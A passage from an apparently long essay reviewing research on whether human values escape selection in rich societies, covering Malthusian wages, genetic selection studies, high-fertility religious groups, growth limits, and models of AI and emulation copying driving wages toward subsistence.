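Some of the evidence supports this division. In the late eighteenth century, a day's wage bought about 7 kg of grain in both southern England and Vienna, but the English wage was worth 8.3 grams of silver and the Viennese wage only 3, so English labourers could buy far more traded goods. Wu also found that the price of barley and oats, the staples of the English poor, explained almost all the effect of wages on births and deaths, although these grains made up only about a tenth of the economy. *The Determinants of Income in a Malthusian Equilibrium* (2023) takes a different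 approach and similarly finds that productivity in industry raises long-run income, while productivity in farming does not.

If productivity in luxuries had grown even slightly faster than productivity in subsistence goods, ordinary people would have become rich over several thousand years. Wu argues that selection between groups prevented this. A village with plenty of flowers attracts people from villages with plenty of bread. The newcomers bring their farming methods and plainer tastes, while few people leave the flower village to spread its ways. Conquest has the same effect if societies that spend heavily on luxury are easier to invade.

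European towns fit the pattern. Between 1600 and 1650, deaths in the towns of northern Europe exceeded births by 0.33% of the population each year, yet the towns grew by 0.32% a year because people moved in from the countryside. Wu then simulated a grid of 100 regions with migration between neighbours. Living standards rose steadily when he left out this kind of selection, but when he included it they showed no upward trend over a wide range of settings, even when the regions were at peace and people copied only methods better than their own.

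In Wu's theory, a taste for luxury can last in a poor society as long as outsiders stay away. If everyone in an isolated village wants more flowers, they grow less food and the population falls. The remaining people have more land each and live better. Outsiders with different tastes end this by moving in or taking over. The theory therefore supports Hanson's later emphasis on selection between cultures more than his original emphasis on individuals who could not risk mistakes.

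But migrants also learn from the people they join, so if newcomers to a rich city take up its tastes, migration spreads the love of luxury instead of diluting it. Wu acknowledges that newcomers may partly assimilate and that there is hardly any data on migration between larger regions. Crowding and disease also killed many people in early modern towns, so the excess of deaths there does not show that luxury was the cause.

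### Slack at the top

Rent gave landowners more than they needed to live on, even when most people had little. Societies in which most people were poor could still build pyramids and cathedrals. The simplest model from Bouscasse and colleagues implies that land's share of England's output was about 46% before industrialisation, given one estimate of how easily labour could replace land. Peasants who owned their fields kept some of this, but much of it went to lords, the crown and the Church. Ashraf and Galor link early farming to the rise of a class that grew no food and helped to found cities and develop writing and science.

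They could also support people who had no children. The Catholic Church barred monks, nuns and, for many centuries, most priests from marrying. Buddhist monasteries also required celibacy. Both traditions lasted for centuries among peasants who lived near subsistence. Celibacy leaves no descendants, but monasteries survived on gifts and rent and by recruiting other people's children. Families sometimes benefited too, because a younger son who became a monk left the family's land undivided for his brother's children.

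Monastic celibacy is strong evidence against Hanson's first premise if adaptive behaviour means having more descendants, but much weaker evidence if it also includes gaining followers, which monks did well. Under either definition, rent let a value as demanding as celibacy survive in a Malthusian economy for as long as its holders kept their land. When Henry VIII confiscated the English monasteries' land in the sixteenth century, organised monastic life in England collapsed within a few years.

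Wealth gave the English aristocracy more choice about how to live than almost anyone else had, but it did not reliably give them more descendants. Clark's figures show that royal and ducal families barely replaced themselves between 1480 and 1679, and he points to early deaths, many of them violent. Violence can't be the whole explanation, because between 1680 and 1729 a smaller share of aristocrats died violently, yet each generation was only 80% as large as the one before. After 1730, each generation was about 50% larger than the last.

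### Smaller families and changed values

Ordinary people in England gained a lasting surplus above subsistence in stages. Productivity began to grow around 1600, but births kept pace with it for a long time, and the population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Clark and Cummins (2008) date the Industrial Revolution to 1770–1800 and the fall in birth rates to 1870–1910, about a century later. They write that after 1910 most economic growth raised living standards rather than population.

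Bouscasse and colleagues think wages could have risen greatly even without smaller families. Steam engines let coal replace human and animal muscle, which had required land to grow food and fodder. In their main model, the importance of land in production fell by almost half between 1760 and 1860. In the version with varying working days, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually have raised wages about 19-fold at the birth rates of 1860. Aoki (2022), in *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence*, gets a similar escape from a model in which coal and imports from the Americas act like a sudden increase in land. But wages in Bouscasse and colleagues' model take centuries to approach their long-run level, so the fall in births may still have made people richer much sooner.

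This complicates Hanson's second premise, that growth loosened the constraint on values. Small families are his best example of maladaptive behaviour that wealth permits, but if Clark and Cummins are right, small families also helped create that wealth by stopping population growth from absorbing the gains. The link between money and children also reversed rather than just weakening. Clark notes that for most of the period since 1870 the rich have had fewer children than the poor, so any heritable trait that helped people grow rich went from becoming more common to becoming less common.

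The political scientist Ronald Inglehart studied more directly how security affects values. Since 1981, interviewers for the World Values Survey, which he led for many years, have questioned people in about a hundred countries. In one set of questions, people choose between national goals. Inglehart classed those who chose order and stable prices as materialists, and those who chose free speech and more say in government as postmaterialists. He found more postmaterialists in rich countries and among people who had grown up in safer times. He argued that people who can take survival for granted as children care more about self-expression for the rest of their lives.

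The surveys show that security and values are correlated, but rich countries also tend to have more schooling, larger cities and different religious histories, any of which might change what people want. Even if security is the cause, selection probably isn't the mechanism, because the change is too fast. For postmaterialists to go from 20% to 50% of a population in one generation through births alone, they would need four times as many surviving children per person as everyone else, and every child would have to share its parents' values. It is more likely that people raised in comfort learned different values. The change in values also doesn't show that people with different values now leave more similar numbers of successors.

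Values can also outlast the conditions that produced them even without slack. Nunn (2022), in *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior*, describes a model in which some people put effort into working out how best to act, while traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation. If traditionalists make up 80% of the population, only 20% of people adopt a better practice in the first generation after conditions change. About half have adopted it after three generations and 89% after ten. Nunn also cites studies of immigrants' descendants, whose family sizes and trust in others still reflect the countries their ancestors left. Some values that look maladaptive today may therefore be habits from earlier conditions that people have not yet changed.

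## Measurements of selection in rich societies today

The science magazine Cosmos quotes and disputes the broadcaster David Attenborough's 2013 claim that humans halted natural selection once they could raise 90 to 95% of their babies. If he were right, Hanson's second premise would hold in its strongest form. Growth would have removed selection through births and deaths, and values would spread only by persuasion and imitation.

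But survival is only one of the things that determine how many successors people leave. Suppose that in a poor village some couples want large families and have six children, while others have four. The larger families have less food for each child, so only a third of their children survive, compared with half in the smaller families, and both kinds of couple raise two. Then vaccines and clean water arrive, and nearly every child survives. Now the couples who want large families raise about six children and the others about four. If children want families of the same size as their parents did, the ratio of people who want large families to those who don't grows by about half each generation. Falling mortality has created selection for wanting a large family, which didn't exist in the village before.

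*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews studies of heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, the heritability of family size was close to zero before birth rates began to fall and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. One likely reason is that couples had gained enough freedom to choose how many children to have, so differences in their preferences began to affect family size.

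### Genetic scores and family size

Geneticists can now measure some of this selection directly using polygenic scores. A person's score is a sum over hundreds of thousands of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with a trait, such as years of schooling, in earlier studies of other people. Researchers compare each person's number of children with the average for people born in the same year. If people with high scores have fewer children than average, the mean score will fall in the next generation. The slope of the relationship between score and relative number of children gives the size of the drop.

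In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, Beauchamp (2016) tested genetic scores for seven traits, including height, body mass and cholesterol, in 3,416 women and 2,571 men of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He found clear selection only on the score for education. A woman whose score was one standard deviation above average had about 3% fewer children than other women of her age, and the figure for men was almost the same. That would lower the average score by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation, equivalent to one week of schooling.

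The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education. If the rest affects family size in the same way, the loss is about 1.3 months of schooling per generation for women and 1.5 for men. Because the sample is small, the true figure for women could be from about half a month to two months, and the range for men is wider. Among the youngest people in the sample, born after 1947, the effect was close to zero, but this group was too small to show whether selection had stopped.

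Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) studied a much larger sample in Iceland. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, they combined the genotypes of 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975 with a genealogy of almost the whole population. Each additional standard deviation on the education score was associated with 0.084 fewer children for women, who had 2.84 on average, and 0.054 fewer for men. It was also associated with having a first child about seven months later for women and five months later for men. This delay slows the spread of high-scoring people's genes even when they have as many children as others, and it accounts for roughly a sixth of the estimated decline in the average score.

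Kong and colleagues estimate that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade between 1910 and 1990. At that rate, it would take 1,000 years to fall by one standard deviation. If the genetic influences that the score misses are declining in the same way, the full genetic component is falling almost three times as fast and would take about 360 years to fall by one standard deviation.

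Mortality and fertility also acted differently on the same trait in the Icelandic data. People with higher education scores tended to live longer but left fewer descendants. Their longer lives did little to spread their genes because most of the deaths came after the age of having children.

In the largest of these studies, *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) calculated 33 scores for 409,629 people in UK Biobank, a medical research database. After adjusting for who volunteers, they found that 23 of the scores were clearly associated with number of children. People whose scores predicted more schooling and higher earnings tended to have fewer children, and people with higher scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) tended to have more. Across 30 years of births, several average scores rose or fell by about 5%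 of a standard deviation, although emigration and differences in who volunteered might explain some of that change.

These associations were typically several times as strong in the poorest households as in the richest. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with an economic theory of fertility. A higher wage makes children easier to afford, but it also raises the income that parents lose by taking time off for childcare. In their model, the lost income matters more to people on low incomes, while the two effects roughly balance for the well paid.

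This gives Hanson some support, because selection on these traits seems weaker among richer people. But selection among the poor has little to do with hunger, and it runs opposite to the pattern Clark found in English wills, where richer men left more surviving children.

A test in the United States only partly confirmed the British pattern. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (Hugh-Jones and Edwards, 2024) examined 68 scores in 8,827 white Americans. The association with family size was stronger among people with below-average incomes for 49 of the scores, but it was stronger among less educated people for only 33, about as many as chance would produce. The direction of selection was much the same among the participants, their parents and their children.

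It is less clear whether this selection will stay the same. In Iceland, the link between the education score and family size disappeared when Kong and colleagues excluded children born to women aged 21 or younger. In Britain, the associations reversed among women who had their first child later. Teenage births have since become much rarer in most rich countries, which may have weakened this selection. But Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that several of the associations had been growing stronger among people born before 1970.

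### What the scores leave out

The main results from all three countries come from people of European descent, and mostly from those who volunteered and lived long enough to give a DNA sample. Adjusting for who volunteers raised the British estimates by 48% on average, so such biases can be large. The results are also correlations, so a variant might appear to reduce family size only because it is more common in families or places where people have fewer children for other reasons.

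Even a perfect score for education would not measure what people value, because two people with the same score can disagree about God, animals and what makes a good life. The Icelandic score accounted for less than 4% of the differences in schooling. Kong and colleagues suggest that it partly reflects a tendency to plan ahead and wait for rewards, which is closer to a value, but they did not measure that tendency.

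People's behaviour can also change in the opposite direction from their genes. Schooling increased throughout the period in which the genetic scores for it declined. In Iceland, the estimated genetic decline would lower average IQ by at most 0.3 points a decade, whereas measured IQ in other countries rose by about 3 points a decade during the middle of the twentieth century. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* notes that selection strongly favoured women who had children early, even as women across Europe and the United States were having them increasingly late.

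These studies show that selection has not stopped, but they provide little evidence about which values are spreading. The change they measure is so slow that new schools, jobs or contraceptives can outweigh it within a generation. To find faster selection on values themselves, we have to look at groups that pass on a whole way of life.

### Religion, the Amish and the Haredim

Religious people tend to have larger families than their secular neighbours, and many of their children keep their parents' religion. *Fertility in Advanced Societies*, a review of fertility research by Balbo, Billari and Mills (2013), describes a study by the sociologists Arieke Rijken and Aart Liefbroer of why people from large families tend to have more children themselves. The link disappeared once Rijken and Liefbroer controlled for how religious the children had become. In that study, at least, parents seem to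 have passed on a preference for large families by passing on their religion.

Genes may play little part in this. Hugh-Jones and Edwards included a genetic score for attending religious services, but it was not among the five scores that clearly predicted how many children Americans had. The score may be too crude to detect an effect. Selection can favour religious values whether children inherit them genetically or learn them.

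The clearest cases are the Amish, a Protestant group in North America who limit their use of modern technology, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that both populations have long doubled every two decades. The Amish numbered 5,000 or 6,000 in 1900 and about 400,000 by the mid-2020s, which is just over six doublings in 125 years. Few outsiders join, so almost all of this growth came from births. About 85% of Amish children, and more in some communities, choose baptism as adults and stay. Israel's Haredim have been growing by about 4% a year, fast enough to double in under 18 years. Estimates of how many people leave depend on who counts as having left, but most people raised Haredi remain Haredi.

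These differences are much larger than those in the genetic studies. If the Amish keep doubling every 20 years, they will match the present population of the United States in about 195 years. To match the present population of the world, they would have to grow 20,000-fold, which would take about 285 years.

But this projection assumes that nothing about the Amish changes. Suppose a generation lasts 30 years and each couple raises 6.7 children, of whom 85% stay Amish. Each couple is then replaced by 5.7 people, so the group grows 2.85-fold per generation, close to its present rate. The table shows how long it would take to grow 20,000-fold if families became smaller or more children left.

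| Children raised per couple | 85% stay | 60% stay |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | about 285 years | about 425 years |
| 4 | about 560 years | about 1,630 years |
| 3 | about 1,220 years | never, because the group shrinks |

With 6.7 children per couple, the group would keep growing even if two-thirds of them left, but with three it could lose only a third without shrinking. The projection is therefore most likely to fail if couples have fewer children and more of those children leave, as might happen if young people came to want the lives they saw outside the group.

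Family size has already fallen among the Hutterites, Hanson's example in 2009. Hutterite women had around ten children each in the mid-twentieth century, but only about half as many by the end of the century. Haredi birth rates in Israel have also fallen from their peak, though Haredi women there still average more than six children.

A group's growth can also depend on the society around it. The Amish sell to their neighbours, buy medical care from them and leave national defence to others. Their rejection of violence is spreading with the rest of their culture partly because the American state protects them. In Israel, many Haredi men study religious texts full time with the help of government support. If such groups became the majority, they would have to provide these things themselves, perhaps by changing their way of life or having smaller families. Selection might then favour the members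 who adapted most easily.

### Will selection bring population growth back?

Collins and Page argue that selection will raise birth rates well beyond a few religious groups. The United Nations' population forecasts assume that once a country has completed its shift to small families, fertility will settle around a long-run average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with an equation that animal breeders use to predict how a trait will respond to selection:

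change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

where f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the size of the family that the average child grows up in, and h² is the heritability of fertility. Children from large families are more numerous, so θ is always larger than f when families differ in size. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average woman has two children. But three of the four children grow up in a family of three, so the average child's family has 2.5.

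Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which θ is one child larger than f. They set heritability at 0.3, in the middle of the range that most studies find. Fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, whatever its level. In their forecast, world fertility at the end of this century is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. They see no reason for population to level off by itself after that.

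Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, deny that inheritance guarantees growth. They divide people into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type and count only daughters, so that one daughter per woman keeps the population steady. If nobody moves from the low type to the high type, the high type shrinks whenever

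p × F < 1

where F is the number of daughters a high-type woman has and p is the proportion of them who remain high-type. This is the same arithmetic as for the Amish.

In their worked example, high-type women have 1.2 daughters, of whom 80% remain high-type, and low-type women have 0.33 daughters, of whom 25% switch to the high type. Although daughters tend to resemble their mothers and high-type women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves, the population shrinks in the long run by about 1.3% per generation. Selection makes about three-quarters of the population high-type but does not reverse the decline.

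Collins and Page disagree with Arenberg and colleagues mainly about whether conditions will stay the same. Collins and Page assume that no new technology or way of life will reduce fertility, though they admit that one could. Arenberg and colleagues expect even the most fertile groups to keep changing. In 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries, which together account for about 60% of the world's births, women born more recently had fewer children by age 30. The same was true in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s, and the number fell about as much among other women.

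Another model, by the demographer Martin Kolk and colleagues, separates the family size people would prefer from the lifestyle they adopt. In the model, as described in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016), 80% of people would prefer a small family at the start, but they adopt that lifestyle only after seeing others live that way. Once a few people do, small families spread quickly. People who still prefer large families then have more children, who inherit the preference, and fertility recovers. Low fertility lasts only if people keep inventing new lifestyles that lead to small families.

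Collins and Page think such inventions may have less and less effect. People who had children despite contraception, careers and rising incomes are a growing share of the population, and only something quite different would lower their fertility. This argument is reasonable for the long run, but Arenberg and colleagues point out that it also implies fertility in rich countries should have been rising for the past half-century, and it has not.

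The inheritance of family size may also be weaker than Collins and Page assume. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* compares people over 40 with different numbers of siblings. In those data, each extra sibling goes with about 4% more children, or 0.08 of a child for someone who would otherwise have two. If we use 0.08 in the equation instead of 0.3, selection raises fertility by less than a tenth of a child per generation. A modest change in housing costs or dating habits could cancel that increase.

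Hanson also doubts that a recovery is near. In his Overcoming Bias post *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he asks why selection did not rescue the declining populations of ancient Greece and Rome, or reverse the fall in fertility over the past few centuries. A co-author of the 2018 paper replied that the question was fair, but that cultural explanations must also show how culture can keep cancelling an effect that builds up over generations. The Danish evidence suggests a partial answer. If family size was barely heritable before birth rates fell, selection on it would have been weak in the ancient world and would have had only a few generations to act in the modern one.

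### How long a human dreamtime could last

A dreamtime could end if people return to subsistence, or if groups with more adaptive values replace those now living in it. Without digital minds, either would probably take centuries.

Groups with high fertility, such as the Haredim and the Amish, would replace today's majority before incomes fell to subsistence. The Haredim number about two million worldwide, and if they and the Amish all doubled every 20 years, they would match today's world population in about 235 years. Most of the beliefs that Hanson considers delusions might then be rare. But the new majority would still live far above subsistence and, as Hanson expects, its values might start to drift like those of the old majority.

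Returning to subsistence would take longer. In rich countries, the average return to labour is now about 20 times what people need to subsist. If it is still at that level when the fast-growing groups become the majority, and output then grows by 2% a year while population grows by 3.5%, income per person would fall by about 1.5% a year. It would reach subsistence after another 200 years, more than four centuries from now. If output stopped growing, the fall would take less than 90 years.

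These dates are early because they assume that the groups keep their high fertility and don't start losing many more of their children. If either assumption fails, as partly happened with the Hutterites, the dreamtime could last much longer. If every large group had too few children to replace itself, the population would shrink, each person would have more land, and people might never return to subsistence, even if innovation slowed. Selection would still change which values were common among those who remained.

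## Growth models: how long output can outrun the number of minds

Slack could stop growing because physical limits slow output, or much sooner because people learn to copy minds cheaply.

### How many doublings are left

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson supported his forecast of a return to subsistence with a calculation. If income doubled only once a century, it would double 10,000 times in a million years and grow by a factor of about 10^3000. By then our descendants might have reached the whole galaxy, which contains roughly 10^70 atoms. Each atom would have to yield more than 10^2900 times as much income as the world earns today.

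Growth becomes implausible after far fewer doublings. An economy that doubles 233 times grows about 10^70-fold, so every atom in the galaxy would have to yield as much as today's entire world economy. That would take about 4,700 years at one doubling every 20 years, which is close to the recent pace, or 233 years at one doubling a year. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) similarly calculates that if technology raised productivity by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, productivity would grow by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

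Other limits are closer. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts and the sun gives off about 4 × 10^26, so power use could double about 44 times before it matched the sun's output. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can now perform about 10^21 operations a second and that this might rise to 10^54 in the long run, which would take about 110 doublings.

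| Limit | Doublings left | At one every 20 years | At one a year | At one a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sun's power | 44 | 880 years | 44 years | under 4 years |
| Long-run computing power | 110 | 2,200 years | 110 years | 9 years |
| One of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy | 233 | 4,700 years | 233 years | 19 years |

Output can grow without using more atoms or energy. A better song or medicine may need no more material than a worse one, so none of these limits is exact. In his 2016 book on emulations, Hanson replied that better designs also become harder to find, and that there is a limit to how much minds like ours can gain from them. This is a judgement about minds, not a law of physics, but it could be wrong by a wide margin and output would still fall short of 10,000 doublings.

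Distance sets a tighter limit than the number of atoms. Suppose settlers leave Earth in every direction at speed v. After t years they have travelled at most vt, so everything they have reached lies inside a sphere of volume

(4/3)π(vt)³

If settlers expand in all directions at a constant speed and matter is spread fairly evenly, their resources grow with the cube of time. The growth rate after t years is then 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. A population that grows by a steady 1% a year grows faster than its resources after year 300. Faster ships raise total resources but not their growth rate, because a higher speed multiplies the total by the same factor at every date. Even at the speed of light, settlers would cover only a small part of the galaxy in 4,700 years, since it is about 100,000 light-years across.

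Matter is concentrated in stars and planets, so growth would come in bursts. Settlers could also raise output for a time by making better use of what they already had. But once they used matter about as well as physics allows, their output could grow no faster in the long run than the volume of space they had reached.

Such an era might feel much longer to emulations than these dates suggest. Hanson guesses that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. At that speed, a month would feel like 83 years, so an economy that doubled every month would seem to grow by only 0.8% a year. The 233 years of annual doublings would feel like 233,000, which leaves time for many long careers and for customs to change many times over.

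But a faster mind doesn't change which of two growth rates is larger. If output doubles every month and the number of minds doubles every three weeks, income per mind falls whether one measures time in calendar months or in subjective years.

### Why cheap copying pushes wages down

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) noted that if economic growth kept accelerating, it would soon exceed the fastest rate at which people can have babies. Income per person would then have to rise until someone invented artificial wombs, or until raw materials or new ideas ran short. Emulations, which he then called uploads, remove the limit on population growth that protects income per person, provided that someone pays for their hardware.

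Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would know everything she knows but would have to find its own clients. She accepts if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

If wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need a gift. A lender can pay for the hardware, and the copy can repay the loan from its earnings and still be glad to exist. So the lawyer makes a copy, and then has the same reason to make another. Each new lawyer lowers the wage a little. She stops when the wage has fallen to the lowest income at which she would agree to one more copy.

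Even if most uploads refused to multiply like this, a few willing ones would be enough to push wages for contract lawyers down to about the lowest that any of those few would accept. Many other lawyers would lose their work, and a large share of the profession would be copies of a single person.

Economic growth raises the wages of copied lawyers only until copying catches up. Suppose clients spend $10,000 a day on contract law, and a lawyer costs $10 a day to run, including loan repayments. Copying is profitable until there are 1,000 lawyers, each earning $10 a day. If the economy grows and clients spend $20,000 a day, the wage rises to $20, and copying is profitable again until there are 2,000 lawyers, each earning $10. Even if clients' spending doubled every week, the wage would keep returning to $10 as long as copying kept up.

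Copying might not keep up if factories could not build computers fast enough. The wage would then stay above the cost of making and powering a computer, but the lawyers would not necessarily keep the difference. People who wanted to run more lawyers would bid for the available computers until the rent on one equaled the whole wage. A lawyer who owned her computer would benefit, but only because she owned it.

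Hanson gave a fuller account of wages in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. In symbols, an emulation's wage is

w = h + T/n + m

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training an emulation for the job, n is the number of trained copies who share that cost, and m is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of work. Suppose training costs $1,000 for each day of a career. A single specialist must earn that on top of her hardware costs, while each of a million copies needs to earn only a tenth of a cent. Rare skills can therefore command high wages without giving their holders any slack, because the money goes to pay for training. Only m is left over.

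The argument assumes free entry, meaning that anyone who can do a job more cheaply can offer to do it. Hanson saw that this might fail if a family of copies agreed on how many copies to make, much as a software company keeps its price above the cost of an extra download. The family would then earn more than its running costs until a rival learned to do the same work.

It also assumes that copying is cheap and quick. Hanson admits that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, which takes time even for a fast mind. A copy of an experienced worker already has what the original learned, so the delay matters most when work is new or differs from one employer to the next.

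Political choices could most easily change the assumption that nobody limits reproduction, for example through a minimum wage. Hanson expects employers to evade a minimum wage with hidden copies and thinks only draconian enforcement could stop them. His argument applies to minds that can decide to copy themselves, or whose copying a lender can pay for. Currently, companies rather than AI systems decide whether to make copies, and they may have reasons to hold back.

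Even with all these assumptions, wages fall only to the lowest income that some willing copy will accept, which may exceed the cost of its hardware. If every copy refused to live without an hour of music a day, wages would have to cover the music. An Econlib reviewer of Hanson's book (2016) expects employers to avoid such people by copying the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. That would bring wages closer to the cost of hardware. The reviewer adds that it would undermine much of Hanson's detailed picture, which assumes that emulations behave as people usually do.

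### Fast growth and falling wages in one model

Hanson announced a mathematical version of the argument in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) and set it out fully in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output depends on labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

The three exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output. While computers are expensive, all labour is human. Once they are cheap enough, investors start buying machines that can do any human job, and L becomes the number of humans plus the number of machine minds.

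Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. General technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and computers halve in price every two years. Without machine minds, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years, much as the world economy did in the twentieth century. With machine minds, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months, because the falling price of computers makes labour cheaper as well.

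Investors keep adding machine minds until another one earns no more than a computer would in any other use. The wage therefore falls as fast as the price of computers, halving every two years. In this model the wage is proportional to output per worker, so if output is growing at 45% a year while the wage falls at 35%, the number of workers must be growing at about 80%, much faster than output, and doubling in a little over ten months. The machine minds can still pay for their computers, which get cheaper at the same rate, but they have nothing left over.

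Humans can do very well in the same economy. If they keep a constant share of the capital, their income per head grows by more than 40% a year. Their wages could also rise if customers insisted on human service for some jobs. When Hanson sets labour's exponent for such jobs at 0.05, the economy still doubles every 27 months, and human wages rise with it.

The model makes growth look smoother than it would be, because it assumes that people can produce any kind of capital instantly. Its numbers also depend on computers continuing to get cheaper at the same pace. Hanson cited a projection based on long-run trends that the world economy would start, in about 2025, to double every year or two. It still grows by only a few per cent a year, which is a reason to distrust the dates, but the argument about copying would hold at almost any growth rate.

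The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached similar conclusions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which discusses multipolar outcomes, where many competing powers have advanced AI and none controls the others. He considers AI systems designed from scratch as well as emulations. If owners can copy digital workers freely, he expects wages to fall below what humans need. People who own capital could become very rich at first, but he warns that their wealth might not last if their numbers kept growing. Bostrom gives more weight than Hanson does to the possibility that a single world authority could prevent all this by controlling reproduction.

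### What human workers might earn

Korinek expects labour to stop being the scarce input when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Once AGI and capable robots exist, people can make more labour available by building more of them, as they now build more machines. Land, energy and raw materials then become the scarce inputs, and eventually matter itself does.

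Korinek describes scenarios he modelled with the economist Donghyun Suh. If AI can do all work within 20 years, growth eventually settles at 18% a year, but wages rise only for a while and collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, the collapse starts in the third. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks but people always keep some. Wages collapse at first, then recover as capital accumulates and labour becomes scarce again. The long-run path of wages therefore depends largely on whether any work remains that only people can or may do.

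Restrepo finds that wages can hold up even when no such work remains. In his model, a worker with a given skill earns

W = A × C

where A is the output that one unit of computing power produces and C is the number of units needed to replace the worker. Suppose a unit produces $3 an hour and replacing a nurse takes ten units. Employing her frees ten units for other work, so she is worth $30 an hour. If the world then gets a thousand times as much computing power, output grows about a thousandfold and she still earns $30. Labour's share of income approaches zero even though she is no poorer.

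Some people may never face an AI competitor. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. AI may leave some supplementary work to people, but only because they do it for less than the computing power needed to replace them would cost. If they demanded more than that, it would become worthwhile to replace them.

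He also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. Suppose a typical 1% of the workforce moved to a region without AI. If only labour and computing power were scarce, they could produce as much there as they did before AI arrived. A competitive economy already uses its workers where they add most, so moving them cannot raise total output. They must therefore already add at least that much where they are. This result applies to total wages, but individual workers could still lose heavily when AI learns their jobs.

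The argument fails if the people in that region also need land or energy that the AI economy would pay more to use. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, he says, total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. If this competition lowered wages, the owners of land and other scarce inputs would therefore gain at least as much as workers lost.

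If a digital mind does the nurse's job, it also produces $30 an hour, but it spends all of that renting ten units of computing power at $3 an hour each. The nurse can spend her $30 on whatever she needs. Her wage gives her slack as long as food, housing and energy cost less than the computing power that would replace her.

Barnett thinks that may not last. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work, and adds land to the inputs:

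Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Here W is the amount of land, and the exponents add up to 1. People and AI systems together make up L. L and K can grow without limit but W cannot, so wages fall as the economy expands unless technology improves.

How far wages fall depends heavily on the importance of land. If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c, land's exponent, is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital would halve wages, and doubling A would restore them. To wipe out today's 20-fold margin over subsistence in rich countries, labour and capital would have to grow about ten trillion-fold. If land's exponent were 0.3 instead, a 22,000-fold increase would be enough. Wages would fall faster still if other inputs were poor substitutes for land.

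Wages could crash much sooner if AI workers multiplied before people could build the factories, roads and power lines to go with them. With the first set of exponents and no growth in other capital, an 1,800-fold increase in labour, or about 11 doublings, would cut wages to a twentieth of their starting level. Barnett accepts that AI might also speed up construction and invention, which could keep wages rising for many years, but he expects them to fall once technology gets close to its physical limits.

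Barnett argues that human subsistence would then no longer put a floor under wages. The energy that AI workers need would set a new, lower floor. He imagines computers taking up so much land that food becomes too expensive for people to feed themselves from their wages. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His equations support these personal estimates but do not produce them. The estimates concern only wages, and Barnett says people might live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

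One critic of Barnett asked why he counts AI as labour rather than capital. More capital usually raises wages, as looms and trains did even though they replaced many workers. The critic expects AI to take over jobs unevenly, with people moving up into management, then into running companies and finally into supervising an economy they own. This is a good objection as long as people remain necessary somewhere in the process, but it doesn't address Barnett's case, in which AI can also do the managing. In the critic's last stage, people live on what they own, so the critic and Barnett agree more about wages than they seem to.

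The critic also asked who would buy the output if nobody had wages. In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cousin_it (2026) answers that demand is only useful to a seller who gets something in return. Lions would eat any spare food, but a farmer gains nothing by feeding them. AI companies could buy energy and parts from one another and pay with their own products. Companies would therefore not necessarily keep human incomes up to avoid losing customers.

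Economists have not settled whether full automation of production would raise or lower wages. Trammell and Korinek conclude that it would greatly speed up growth and cut labour's share of income, but that its effect on wages would depend on how important natural resources are, which technologies improve, and whether doubling all inputs doubles output.

### The extreme case for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, covers a much shorter period, modeling the American economy to 2030. In the model, AI takes over some tasks in office and professional jobs, but not physical work, and people who lose their jobs need time to find new ones. The three scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached.

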